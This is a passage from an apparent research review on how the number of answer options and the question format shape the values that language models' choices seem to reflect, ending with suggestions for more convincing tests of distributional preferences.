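The number of options also affects which values a model's choices reflect. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared choices between two options with choices among four. In dilemmas where the model had to act, the extra options led to fewer choices that reflected justice or care and more that reflected wisdom or cooperation. People's choices shifted in the same direction, so the effect isn't unique to language models. A test with only two options can therefore make a value look more important to a model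 than it would be in a situation with more options.

Overall, the evidence suggests that models' answers depend more on the particular question than on stable distributional values. When the question format stays the same, a model can choose consistently enough for a utility function to predict its answers. But changes to the question that shouldn't matter to someone who holds a distributional value alter the strength of the model's preferences, and sometimes their direction. A more convincing test would vary one feature at a time, allow neutral answers, and check whether the same preference appears when the model controls an allocation. Researchers would also have to repeat it on models released since these experiments.
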